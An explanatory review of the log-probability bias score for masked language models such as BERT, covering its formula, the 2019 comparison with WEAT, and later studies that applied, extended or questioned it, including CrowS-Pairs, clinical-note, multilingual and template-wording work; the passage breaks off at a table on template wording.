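# Keita Kurita's log-probability bias score for masked language models: how later research used and questioned it

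## How the score works and what the 2019 paper found

The log-probability bias score (LPBS) measures social bias in language models that predict missing words. It compares how much a word such as "programmer" raises a model's probability of "he" with how much it raises the probability of "she". Keita Kurita, Nidhi Vyas, Ayush Pareek, Alan W Black and Yulia Tsvetkov, of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed the score in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), a paper for the First Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing.

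Kurita and colleagues designed the score for BERT, a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019) trained the model on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hid most of these, and had the model recover the picked tokens from the text on both sides. Given a sentence with a blank, the trained model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary of about 30,000.

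Developers usually adapt BERT to a task other than filling blanks, such as sorting texts into categories, by training it further on labelled examples. Bias can therefore be measured before or after this training, and *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) divides the available metrics accordingly. Intrinsic metrics measure bias in the pre-trained model, while extrinsic metrics measure it in the output of a system built for a task, such as guessing people's professions from their biographies. LPBS is intrinsic, and later studies tested whether its results are related to extrinsic ones.

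### Why vector tests gave unclear results on BERT

The established intrinsic metric in 2019 was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one concept with another. WEAT replaces reaction times with distances between word vectors, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. For a word *w* and two lists of trait words *A* and *B*, it computes

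$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

where the cosine is high when two vectors point the same way. Suppose *A* holds career words and *B* family words. WEAT averages *s* over a list of men's names and over a list of women's names, takes the difference, and divides it by the standard deviation of *s* across all the names. The quotient is the effect size. For a p-value, the test reshuffles the names into two arbitrary groups and counts how often the reshuffled difference beats the real one.

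WEAT worked on GloVe, an older set of vectors with one fixed vector per word, but BERT's vector for "John" changes with the sentence around it. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) worked around this with templates, which are short sentences with a slot for the word being tested. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into templates that carry as little meaning as possible, such as "This is [word]", and runs WEAT on the vectors of the resulting sentences.

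The results on BERT were inconsistent. The sentence test that pairs flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words gave a significant effect of 0.62. The test of men's and women's names against career and family words gave 0.08, and the test of European American and African American names against pleasantness gave 0.05, neither of them significant. Two tests that should give similar results, one linking gender to maths and art and the other to science and art, had p-values of 10⁻⁵ and 0.14. May and colleagues suspected that the templates carried more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity was a poor measure for sentence vectors. They also warned that SEAT can detect bias but not rule it out.

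A null result from SEAT may also reflect the choice of sentence vector as much as any absence of gender or racial bias. For BERT, SEAT uses the vector of the special marker that opens every input, and Devlin and colleagues state in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence until the model is fine-tuned.

### The procedure and the formula

Kurita and colleagues left the vectors aside and read off BERT's predictions, which is the thing BERT was trained to produce. Their procedure has four steps:

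1. Write a template with one slot for a group word, which names a social group ("he", "she"), and one for a trait word, the job, skill or quality whose link to the group is in question. An example is "[group] is a [trait]".
2. Put in the trait word, leave the group slot blank, and record the probability of the group word there. For "[blank] is a programmer", this is the probability of "he".
3. Blank out the trait word as well, giving "[blank] is a [blank]", and record the probability of the same group word in the group slot. This is the group word's prior.
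4. Divide the probability from step 2 by the prior and take the logarithm.

The result is the association score, which Kurita and colleagues named the "increased log probability score". It is positive when the trait word makes the group word likelier than the bare sentence frame does. LPBS is the association score of one group word minus that of another, for the same trait word. (Kurita and colleagues use "target" for the group word and "attribute" for the trait word. Several later papers use the two terms the other way round.)

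Write *P*(he | *t*) for the probability of "he" with trait word *t* visible, and *P*₀(he) for the prior. Then

$$\mathrm{LPBS}(t)=\log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid t)}{P_0(\text{he})}-\log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid t)}{P_0(\text{she})}$$

and, since the logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms, the terms can change places:

$$\mathrm{LPBS}(t)=\log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid t)}{P(\text{she}\mid t)}-\log\frac{P_0(\text{he})}{P_0(\text{she})}$$

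The score is the log ratio of the two group words' probabilities minus the log ratio of their priors, so 0 is neutral. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) uses the same quantity without the logarithm. It divides the probability ratio of "he" to "she" by the ratio of their priors, so 1 is neutral.

An example shows how much the second term can matter. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) reports that for "[blank] is a doctor", BERT gives "he" a probability of 62% and "she" 32%. Suppose, with figures invented for this example, that the priors are 40% for "he" and 10% for "she". With natural logarithms, the association score of "he" is log(0.62/0.40) = 0.44 and that of "she" is log(0.32/0.10) = 1.16, so LPBS is −0.72. On this score "doctor" leans female, although BERT still gives "he" almost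 twice the probability of "she", because "he" was four times as likely as "she" before the word "doctor" appeared. Later researchers disagree about whether a measure of bias should discard that initial four-to-one preference.

The rearranged formula has another consequence for reading the paper's results. The prior does not depend on the trait word, so for a given template and pair of group words, subtracting it shifts every trait word's score by the same amount. The trait words keep the same order from most to least male-leaning, and only where zero falls among them can change.

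### The comparison with WEAT

Kurita and colleagues tested whether the score detects known human biases by running it on five of the word sets from WEAT, using the smaller standard version of BERT, which ignores capital letters. They computed the mean LPBS of each trait word, took the difference between the averages for two lists of trait words (career and family, say), and divided it by the standard deviation. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) points out that this calculation follows WEAT's, with the association score replacing the cosine. They also ran WEAT on both GloVe and BERT's final-layer vectors for individual words.

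| Word set | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | LPBS on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European/African American, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Male/female, career/family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Male/female, maths/arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Male/female, science/arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

*Effect sizes. An asterisk marks significance at p < 0.01.*

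LPBS showed a significant effect on every set, with effect sizes from 0.85 to 1.13, while WEAT on BERT showed no significant effect on any of them. Kurita and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes these biases and that their method is more sensitive to them than WEAT.

The comparison, however, used different group words for WEAT and LPBS. WEAT used the original lists, which included first names, minus the words missing from BERT's vocabulary. Many of those words made the templates ungrammatical and so had very low probabilities. For LPBS, the team replaced them with a few common words: "flower" and "insect" with their plurals, "black" and "white", and "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women". The second row of the table therefore compares WEAT results for people's names with LPBS results for two colour words in templates such as "[group] people are [trait]".

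The significance tests also differ, because WEAT reshuffles the group words and LPBS reshuffles the trait words. In the second row, WEAT's effect on BERT is larger than that of LPBS (1.00 against 0.89), but only the LPBS effect is significant. Only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. Five names a side can be split into two equal groups in only 252 ways, and a result passes p < 0.01 only if at most two of those splits give a larger effect. The pleasant and unpleasant lists start from 25 words each, so they can be split in far more ways. Kurita and colleagues attribute the lack of significance on GloVe in that row to the shortage of names. The same shortage could explain the lack of significance on BERT, where WEAT's effect is almost the same size.

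Some of the other rows do favour the new method. On career and family words, WEAT gave a strong, significant effect in GloVe with the reduced vocabulary, so missing words cannot fully explain why its effect on BERT was only 0.50. But nothing in the table supports the prior correction in particular. An effect size compares trait words with each other, and the correction shifts all their scores by the same constant, which cancels out. The experiment therefore compares probabilities with vectors, whether or not the prior is included.

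Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, later reran three of the five sets with simplified word lists like those of the original. The effect for the race set was almost the same, at 0.91. The effect fell from 0.87 to 0.41 for flowers and insects and from 1.12 to 0.54 for career and family, and neither was still significant. The flowers and insects result depended on how they prepared the trait words. Following a comment in the original code, they had changed nouns into adjectives, or dropped them where they could not. When they left the nouns alone, the effect rose to 0.63 and became significant. With the full WEAT lists, it was 0.09. Across all their tests, the cosine methods gave more significant results than LPBS did, the reverse of the 2019 finding. The sensitivity that Kurita and colleagues reported seems to depend a good deal on the choice of words.

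### Pronoun resolution

The paper's extrinsic test used pronoun resolution, which means working out whom a "he" or "she" refers to. Kurita and colleagues used GAP, a set of 8,908 human-labeled, ambiguous pronoun-name pairs from Wikipedia. They trained a small neural network on BERT's vectors for the pronoun and two candidate names to choose the first name, the second name or neither.

The training set held 1,000 pronouns of each gender. "Neither", which leaves the pronoun without a referent, was the right answer for 10.3% of the male pronouns and 9.8% of the female ones. The system nevertheless gave "neither" a higher average probability for female pronouns (13.9%) than for male ones (11.5%), a significant difference (p = 0.007). Kurita and colleagues attribute this to BERT because the training set was balanced. It was balanced in the number of pronouns, but passages about women and about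 men could still differ in other ways that make the referent harder to find.

To relate these results to LPBS, the team extracted 20 topics from the passages, including sport, politics and family life. They calculated the LPBS of each topic's 15 most prominent words in the template "[group] are interested in [trait]", with "men" and "women" as the group words, and added up the results, weighted by prominence, to score the topic. They then scored each passage by its mix of topics. The Spearman correlation (which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1) between how strongly a passage's score leaned male and the probability that the system left a female pronoun without a referent was 0.207.

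The link is unlikely to be chance (p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹), but it is weak. A correlation of 0.207 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, so the paper's introduction overstates the link when it calls the two "highly correlated". The paper also doesn't give the matching figure for male pronouns. If passages about football or generals are harder for the system, it would also leave "he" without a referent more often in them, and the correlation would have little to do with gender.

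### Job titles, skills and character traits

The last experiment applied the score to words that might matter in hiring. Kurita and colleagues took the job titles from the 1,000 best-paid entries in the salary records of Montgomery County, Maryland, 17,649 technology skills from the occupational database O\*NET, and 234 positive and 292 negative adjectives for character. They found a stronger association with "he" than with "she" for 88.5% of the job titles, 84.0% of the skills, 80.0% of the positive traits and 78.9% of the negative ones. They took this as proof of a strong preference for male pronouns and as a reason for concern about using BERT to filter job applications.

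The figure for job titles looks like a familiar stereotype about well-paid work, but the paper has no list of badly paid jobs for comparison. The adjective results are harder to read as a stereotype about men. A stereotype links a group to some qualities and not others, but about four fifths of the good qualities and a similar share of the bad ones lean male. Kurita and colleagues do not raise this point, and the explanation that follows is an inference from their formula that they did not test.

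The score already subtracts the general advantage of "he" over "she", so that advantage cannot by itself explain why nearly everything leans male. The position of zero might explain it, because a positive LPBS means only that "he" is more likely relative to "she" with the trait word in the sentence than with a second blank in its place. If "she" is unusually likely in a sentence like "[blank] is [blank]", almost any real word in the second slot, flattering or not, will look male by comparison. BERT may also shift towards "he" whenever a sentence describes a person, which would be a kind of bias, though not one about particular traits. The four percentages cannot separate these explanations, because each counts the words on one side of a zero set by the prior.

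## Studies that applied or extended the score

### Professions in English and German

The 2019 experiment on job titles had no list of jobs expected to lean female. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) supplied one in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*. They took three groups of 20 professions from US labour statistics. Women hold at least 88% of the jobs in one group, at most 3.3% in another and about half in the third. They put each profession into five templates, such as "[group] works as a [trait]" and "[group], the [trait], had a good day at work", with 18 group words or phrases such as "my mother" and "my son". The resulting data set, BEC-Pro, has 5,400 sentences in English and 5,400 in German.

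The team followed Kurita's procedure on the standard English BERT, with one addition for job titles of several words. To get the prior for "My son is a medical records technician", they masked each word of the job title separately, leaving three masks after "is a". The prior therefore depends on the length of the job title, and the correction no longer shifts every trait word by the same amount.

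| Professions | English: female words | English: male words | English: male minus female | The same after mitigation | German: male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | −0.83 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.08 | −0.68 |
| Female-dominated | 0.50 | −0.68 | −1.18 | −0.50 | −0.71 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.78 |

*Mean association scores in BEC-Pro and the differences between them.*

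In English, the score separates the groups of professions in the order that labour statistics predict, and not every job leans male. The balanced professions do lean male, at 0.40, and Bartl and colleagues conclude that the default worker is culturally male. Part of the 0.40 could come from where the prior sets the zero point. It is harder to explain this way why the balanced professions score closer to the male-dominated ones (0.59 away) than to the female-dominated ones (1.58 away).

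To reduce the bias, the team swapped the gender of the nouns, pronouns and first names in GAP's Wikipedia passages and trained BERT on the result for three more rounds. The gap between male and female words shrank in all three groups of professions. For male-dominated professions, the association of the female words rose by 0.96 and that of the male words by only 0.05. Balanced professions followed the same pattern. For female-dominated professions, the change came mainly from the male words, whose association rose by 0.55, while that of the female words fell by 0.14. The study reports no comparison with a model trained on the original passages, so the swapping may not account for the whole reduction.

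The scores from a German BERT hardly differ between professions stereotyped as male and those stereotyped as female. German has masculine and feminine forms for most professions, and Bartl and colleagues matched the form to the group word, as in "Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau" ("my mother, the firefighter"). The profession's ending therefore reveals the gender of the hidden word, so associations are high for both kinds of profession, at about 1.4 for male words and 2.1 for female words. Bartl and colleagues attribute the higher scores for female words to the feminine ending, which is a clearer signal than the unmarked masculine form. The formula also doesn't fit these sentences well, because LPBS compares two group words for the same trait word, and here each group word has a different trait word.

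### Diagnoses in clinical notes

In *Hurtful Words* (2020), Zhang, Lu and colleagues applied the score to patients and diagnoses. They started from SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific text, and trained it further on notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one US hospital. Their templates imitate doctors' shorthand, such as "this is a 50 yo [group] with a hx of [trait]", where "hx" means "history".

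The study used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for each of eight medical topics instead of an effect size. The test takes the difference between the male and female association scores in each pair, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the ranks favoring one gender outweigh those favoring the other.

| Topic | Templates | SciBERT | Clinical BERT | Men among patients with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
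| Addiction | 2,048 | −0.11 | 0.54* | 57.4% |
| Heart disease | 18,000 | −0.13* | 0.62* | 58.7% |
| Diabetes | 3,600 | −0.15 | 1.07* | 56.3% |
| "Do not resuscitate" | 256 | 0.04 | 0.72* | 51.9% |
| Painkillers | 480 | −0.83 | −0.18 | 56.9% |
| HIV | 3,600 | −0.19 | 1.86* | 64.6% |
| Hypertension | 10,800 | −0.02 | 0.84* | 55.8% |
| Mental illness | 9,000 | −0.25* | 0.35* | 48.4% |

*Male minus female association scores, calculated from the published means. An asterisk marks significance at p < 0.01.*

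SciBERT showed a statistically significant difference on two of the eight topics, both leaning female. After training on the notes, the differences on seven topics were significant, all leaning male. Significance is a poor guide to the size of a difference, though. SciBERT's difference of 0.83 on painkillers was not significant with 480 templates, while its difference of 0.13 on heart disease was significant with 18,000.

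Zhang and colleagues warn that a significant score does not necessarily mean unintended bias. Many conditions are more common in one sex, and a model that has learned this difference will also have a non-zero LPBS. They therefore compared the scores with published disease rates and with the share of men among the patients concerned. They give hypertension as an example of a suspect result. It is about equally common in both sexes, but the notes mention it more often for men, and the model associates it more with men.

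The share of men in the notes does not seem to explain that result either. About 56% of the patients in the study's main diagnosis data are men, as are 55.8% of those with hypertension. The prior is supposed to remove a general majority like this, so the score for hypertension should be close to zero, but it is 0.84. The score for mental illness leans male although most of the patients with that label are women. Zhang and colleagues do not make this comparison. One possible reason for these scores is that the prior sets the zero point in the wrong place, as it may have done for the 2019 job titles.

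The team also built classifiers on the clinical model for 57 prediction tasks, such as whether a patient has a given disease. In 13 of them, recall (the share of true cases that a classifier finds) differed significantly between men and women, and it was higher for men in eight of the 13. The team did not test whether the topics with a high LPBS also had large gaps in recall.

### More than two groups

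A difference needs exactly two groups, which is awkward for nationality or religion. Ahn and Oh (2021), in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*, replaced it with a variance. Their Categorical Bias (CB) score takes the association score of every group word for a given trait word and measures how widely the scores spread:

$$\mathrm{CB}=\frac{1}{|K|\,|A|}\sum_{k\in K}\sum_{t\in A}\operatorname{Var}_{n\in N}\left(\log\frac{P_k(n\mid t)}{P_{0,k}(n)}\right)$$

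Here *K* is the set of templates, *A* the trait words and *N* the group words. In an invented example with three countries and the template "A person from [group] is an enemy", the model gives the countries probabilities of 8%, 2% and 1% when "enemy" is visible, and their prior probabilities are 4%, 2% and 2%. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 2, 1 and 0.5, whose natural logarithms are 0.69, 0 and −0.69. The mean of these logarithms is 0, and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.32. CB is the mean of such variances over all trait words and templates. It is zero if each trait word raises or lowers every country's probability by the same factor.

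Ahn and Oh call the two-group case of their Categorical Bias (CB) score equivalent to Kurita's log-probability bias score (LPBS). This is nearly right, but CB keeps only the size of LPBS and loses its sign, because CB is a variance and the variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference. A high CB shows that some group stands out, but not which one or whether the association is flattering.

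Ahn and Oh tested BERT models for six languages with 30 countries and 70 social positions, such as "professor" and "refugee". For the "enemy" sentence, the most likely country after correction was America in the English and German models, Japan in the Korean model, China in the Turkish model and Turkey in the Chinese model.

The totals are harder to interpret. CB was 0.81 for the English model, 15.29 for the Korean one and 65.41 for the Chinese one. For multilingual BERT, a single model trained on many languages, it was 0.66 in English and 392.89 in Korean. A variance of 393 means a standard deviation of about 20 on the natural-log scale, or a factor of several hundred million in probability, which is larger than any stereotype could plausibly produce. Ahn and Oh attribute this to the model's weakness in languages with little training text, although they note that Chinese, where it scored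 208.28, is not one of them. Their method may also contribute, because they multiply the token probabilities when a country's name consists of several tokens. This can produce extremely small numbers, and the variance squares the distances between their logarithms.

The same doubt applies to other comparisons between languages. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) ranks models by CB and finds the least gender bias in Persian and the most in Greek. Some of that difference could come from how well each model handles its language.

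### Software and other uses

Two software packages now include LPBS. One of them, *The BIAS Detection Framework*, belongs to an EU-funded project on recruitment software and is meant for languages including German, Dutch, Icelandic, Norwegian, Turkish and Italian. Grammatical templates are hard to write in languages with gender and case, so its developers dropped the sentence and put the group word next to the trait word. They acknowledge that these are not complete sentences, but expect the scores to support other measurements or catch biases that other methods miss. This approach avoids verbs and articles but keeps the gendered endings of profession words, which spoiled the German results in BEC-Pro.

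*FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) implements LPBS and the CB score in a Python package. The user supplies a model, sentences with two blanks, the trait words, and the group words, which come in pairs for LPBS and in larger sets for CB. The package also gives access to BEC-Pro. It makes the score easy to run on any list of words but leaves the choice of words to the user, and Husse and Spitz found that this choice can determine whether a result is significant.

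*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) turns association scores into percentages. For each profession, it combines the scores across all templates into one score for male words and one for female words, then applies a softmax, which converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With two groups, the shares depend only on the difference between the scores, so this is LPBS on another scale. A difference of 0 gives 50% male, and a difference of 0.99 gives 73%. For models that predict text from left to right, the study instead uses the loss on the whole sentence, which measures how badly the model predicts it.

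Henlein and Mehler (2022), in *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, used the association score to measure everyday knowledge rather than bias. They tested how strongly models associate objects with rooms, parts with objects, and objects with actions. They could compare the scores with an external standard, which studies of stereotypes usually lack. For rooms, this was how often objects appear in a collection of labelled indoor scenes.

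They also adapted the score to left-to-right models such as GPT-2, which cannot fill a blank in mid-sentence. The model continues an unfinished sentence, such as "In the kitchen is usually a", and the score uses the probability of the next word. To compute the prior, they replaced "kitchen" with a neutral expression.

Henlein and Mehler report results with and without dividing by the prior, so their experiment tests the correction itself, which the 2019 comparison with WEAT could not do. The results for rooms are mixed. When GPT-J, the largest of their left-to-right models, predicted the object from the room, the correction raised the agreement with the real scenes from 0.32 to 0.42 (on a scale from 0 to 1). When it predicted the room from the object, the correction lowered the agreement from 0.56 to 0.41. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo showed the same pattern. The correction seems to help in some prediction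 tasks and to remove useful information in others. Small classifiers trained on the models' vectors did better than either version, reaching 0.74 for GPT-J, but they learned from labelled examples.

### CrowS-Pairs: the same problem in reverse

*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes LPBS alongside another established measure for BERT, the CrowS-Pairs scoring rule, which is related to LPBS but does not reuse it. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write pairs of sentences that differ only in the words identifying a group, with one sentence more stereotypical than the other. They kept 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias.

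The rule has to deal with the fact that some group words are commoner than others. In the example "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend", a model may find "John" likelier simply because the name is frequent. LPBS would divide that advantage out. Nangia and colleagues never ask for the probability of the name. They leave "John" and "his" visible, hide the shared words ("ran", "into", "old" and so on) one at a time, and add up the log probabilities:

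$$\mathrm{score}(S)=\sum_{u\in U}\log P(u\mid U_{\setminus u},M)$$

where *U* is the set of shared words, *U* without *u* is what remains when one of them is hidden, and *M* is the set of words that differ. This is a pseudo-log-likelihood, restricted to the shared words. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence gets the higher total, and 50 is neutral. BERT scored 60.5, and the newer masked models RoBERTa and ALBERT scored 64.1 and 67.0.

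The two approaches are closer than they look. By Bayes' rule, *P*(he | *t*)/*P*(he) equals *P*(*t* | he)/*P*(*t*). Take logarithms, subtract the same expression for "she", and *P*(*t*) cancels:

$$\mathrm{LPBS}(t)=\log P(t\mid\text{he})-\log P(t\mid\text{she})$$

If a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, correcting for the frequency of the group word is equivalent to predicting the trait word from the group word. The methods can disagree because BERT's predictions for different blanks need not be consistent, and because CrowS-Pairs scores every word the two sentences in a pair share, not only the trait word. LPBS also measures how strong a preference is, while CrowS-Pairs counts narrow and overwhelming preferences equally.

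In *Dutch CrowS-Pairs*, Strazda and Spanakis (2025) translated and corrected 1,463 of the CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs and kept the original scoring for masked models. Two Dutch models each scored 54.82, compared with 61.45 for English BERT on a revised English set. For left-to-right models, instead of using probabilities, they prompted the model to choose the more likely sentence.

Barbosa, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *AmchiBias*, wrote 313 pairs about communities in the Indian state of Goa, in English and Konkani. Many community names split into several tokens. If only one token of a word is hidden, the rest of the word can make it easy to guess, which inflates the score of rare words. They therefore also hid the later tokens of the same word. They also checked whether each model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

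The five models scored between 50.2 and 62.3 in English and between 49.2 and 53.4 in Konkani, which is close to neutral. For multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, the neutral scores reflect ignorance of Konkani, since they picked the meaningful Konkani sentence only 43.5% and 52.7% of the time. On the CB score, multilingual BERT's weakness in Korean had instead looked like extreme bias. IndicBERT-v2 picked the meaningful Konkani sentence 91.4% of the time and still scored 49.2. Barbosa and colleagues attribute this to a lack of knowledge about Goan society, because in English the same model showed more bias towards groups known throughout India than towards groups known only in Goa.

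## What the score counts as bias, and how far templates can be trusted

### Which harms the score can show

A high LPBS shows that a model links a word to one group more than to another, but not whether the link harms anyone. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, found that research on bias in language systems often leaves that question open. They read 146 papers and sorted them by the problem that motivated each one and by the technique it proposed. Their findings are about vague motives and techniques that don't match them, whatever kind of test sentence a paper uses, though researchers sometimes cite the survey as a criticism of template sentences.

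The survey separates allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs, credit or other resources unfairly, from representational harms, where it stereotypes, demeans or ignores a group. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Fifty papers gave stereotyping as a motive, and 58 proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. About 16% of the papers named both an immediate harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant allocational one, usually an imagined effect on résumé filters. Many of these papers justified their choice of topic by the imagined effect, even when they did not measure it.

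The 2019 paper fits this description. The survey's appendix lists both allocational harm and stereotyping as the paper's motives, but only stereotyping for its technique. Kurita and colleagues warned about résumé filters but tested none. Whatever BERT had learned before, a filter built on it might learn to ignore gender or might learn from past hiring decisions to favor men, and LPBS cannot show which would happen.

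The survey also gives reasons to defend the score. Its first recommendation is to treat representational harms as harmful in themselves, because language helps to maintain social hierarchies. On this view, measuring stereotypes is useful even if no hiring system ever uses the model. Blodgett and colleagues also criticise the field for ignoring research from other disciplines, but they exempt papers on stereotyping because WEAT, whose word lists Kurita and colleagues reused, draws on social psychology.

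The defence is weaker for a model whose output people rarely see. The survey's example of a representational harm is a search engine, whose results people see, but few people see the probability that BERT gives to a pronoun. Delobelle and Berendt (2022), in *FairDistillation*, nevertheless count the encoding of stereotypes in a pre-trained model as a representational harm. Under the survey's second recommendation, they would need to explain whom this harms and how. Users of LPBS would also need to say which associations are objectionable, since some diseases really are more common in one sex, as the study of clinical notes warned.

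### Whether to subtract the prior

Kurita and colleagues subtract the prior because a model might otherwise favor "he" for "programmer" only because it favors "he" in general. In *RobBERT*, Delobelle, Winters and Berendt (2020) treated that general preference as the problem. They trained RobBERT, a Dutch masked language model, on 39 gigabytes of web text and put a translated list of professions into three templates. They then compared the ranks of "hij" ("he") and "zij" ("she") among the model's guesses for the blank, without correcting for the prior.

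One template, "[blank] goes to a [profession]", was a control in which the pronoun and the profession refer to different people. As expected, the ranks did not follow the gender that people associate with each profession, but "hij" ("he") always ranked above "zij" ("she"). In the other two templates, the pronoun and the profession refer to the same person, and the ranks did follow the stereotype, but "hij" still ranked higher for every profession except "actrice" ("actress"). The team suspected that the training data contained more text about men than about women.

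LPBS would miss a model's general preference for one gender. Suppose a model gives "he" 90% and "she" 10% in every sentence, with or without a profession. Every association score is then zero, and so is LPBS. *Stereotype and Skew* (de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to separate two kinds of bias. It calls a general preference for one gender "skew" and the matching of genders to professions "stereotype". In its example, a classifier that assigns only male pronouns has a great deal of skew and no stereotype.

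They measured skew and stereotype on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two professions, such as a physician and a secretary. They also applied Kurita's correction, dividing each pronoun's probability by its probability in the same sentence with both professions hidden. This removed skew but increased stereotype. Among uncorrected models, too, those with less skew tended to have more stereotype, so a model that scores well on one measure may score badly on the other.

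The uncorrected comparison shows which pronoun the model would put in the blank. That matters for a system that has to produce a pronoun, such as a translation system working from a language without gendered pronouns. LPBS shows whether a profession pushes the model towards "he" or "she", compared with the same sentence with the profession blanked out. The two results can differ without either being wrong, as they did for "doctor" in the earlier worked example.

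Delobelle and Berendt later tried to remove the general preference. They trained a smaller model to reproduce RobBERT's predictions, a method called distillation, but first averaged RobBERT's probabilities for "hij" and "zij". They compared this model with RobBERTje, a distilled version of RobBERT made without the averaging.

| Dutch model | Mean rank difference | LPBS |
|---|---|---|
| RobBERT | −7.47 | 1.13 |
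| RobBERTje | −6.66 | −0.45 |
| Smaller copy with averaged pronouns | −3.98 | 1.14 |

*A negative rank difference means that "hij" ranks higher. A positive LPBS means that the associations follow stereotypes.*

The averaging nearly halved the advantage that "hij" had in RobBERT, and the number of professions for which "zij" ranked higher rose from 1 to 15, but LPBS did not change. Delobelle and Berendt do not count this as a failure, because their method corrects the prior, which LPBS leaves out. Some Dutch professions have a feminine form, so a link between profession and pronoun can come from grammar. They call such a link "not necessarily undesirable, but the prior is".

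The middle row of the table complicates this explanation. Plain distillation, with no intervention on gender, moved LPBS from 1.13 to −0.45 but left most of the preference for "hij" in place. *RobBERTje* (2022) relies on LPBS and describes the distilled models as correcting the stereotyping, and all but one of them as overcompensating. The ranks suggest that little had changed. Compared with the RobBERTje model, which is the fairer baseline, the averaging raised LPBS by 1.59. Delobelle and Berendt suggest that distillation may weaken learned associations in general, but leave the question to future work. Until someone explains the effect, LPBS is poor evidence for or against any method of reducing bias that also shrinks the model.

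### Hidden words and complete sentences

The ranks and LPBS both depend on how a model fills a blank. In *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) object that many finished systems never have to fill one. For example, a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative receives complete sentences and works from the vectors BERT computes for them. They therefore argue that biases tied to masked words should not influence the measurement. They also object to templates because artificial sentences do not reflect how people use a word and because the researcher has to choose the stereotypes in advance.

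Their alternative, All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL), gives the model the complete sentence and has it predict every token, including the ones it can see:

$$\mathrm{AUL}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\log P(w_i\mid S)$$

Here *S* is the sentence, |*S*| its length in tokens and *w*ᵢ its *i*th token. The bias score is a percentage of pairs, as in CrowS-Pairs. The model does not copy its input perfectly, because its vectors compress the sentence and lose detail. BERT recovered 82.8% of the tokens in the CrowS-Pairs sentences and RoBERTa 99.5%. When Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words, these figures fell to 69.6% and 80.8%, so the predictions depend on more than copying.

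AUL gave lower bias scores than the CrowS-Pairs rule: 52.9 against 58.6 for BERT, and 62.4 against 65.5 for RoBERTa. It also more closely matched human judgments of which pairs express a bias. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the older measures overestimate bias, partly because words for advantaged groups are more common. They showed this by hiding every word in both sentences of each pair. RoBERTa still preferred the stereotypical sentence in 65.1% of the pairs biased towards an advantaged group, but in 37.1% of those biased towards a disadvantaged one.

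That part of the criticism is weaker against LPBS, which subtracts the advantage of common words. The experiments did not include LPBS, so they do not show how its results would change without masks. AUL only partly resolves the original objection, because it still uses the model's word predictions, which a review classifier does not need either.

Liu (2024), in *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models*, keeps AUL but objects to counting how often the stereotyped sentence scores higher. If a model scores the stereotype slightly higher in half the pairs and the opposite much higher in the other half, the count gives a neutral 50. Liu instead fits a normal distribution to each set of sentence scores and compares the two distributions. LPBS avoids this problem, but the 2019 percentages for job titles and character traits share it because they are also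 based on a count.

### Changing the wording

The wording of a template can affect this same kind of percentage. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, ran LPBS on RoBERTa with Kurita's template "[group] is [trait]" and lists of positive and negative traits. They then replaced "is" with "was", "tends to be", "is prone to being" and "can be described as", keeping the new versions that a majority of a small group of language-processing experts accepted.

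| Wording | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| "was" | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| "can be described as" | 6.09% | 2.74% |
| Mean of the four new wordings | 52.50% | 55.27% |

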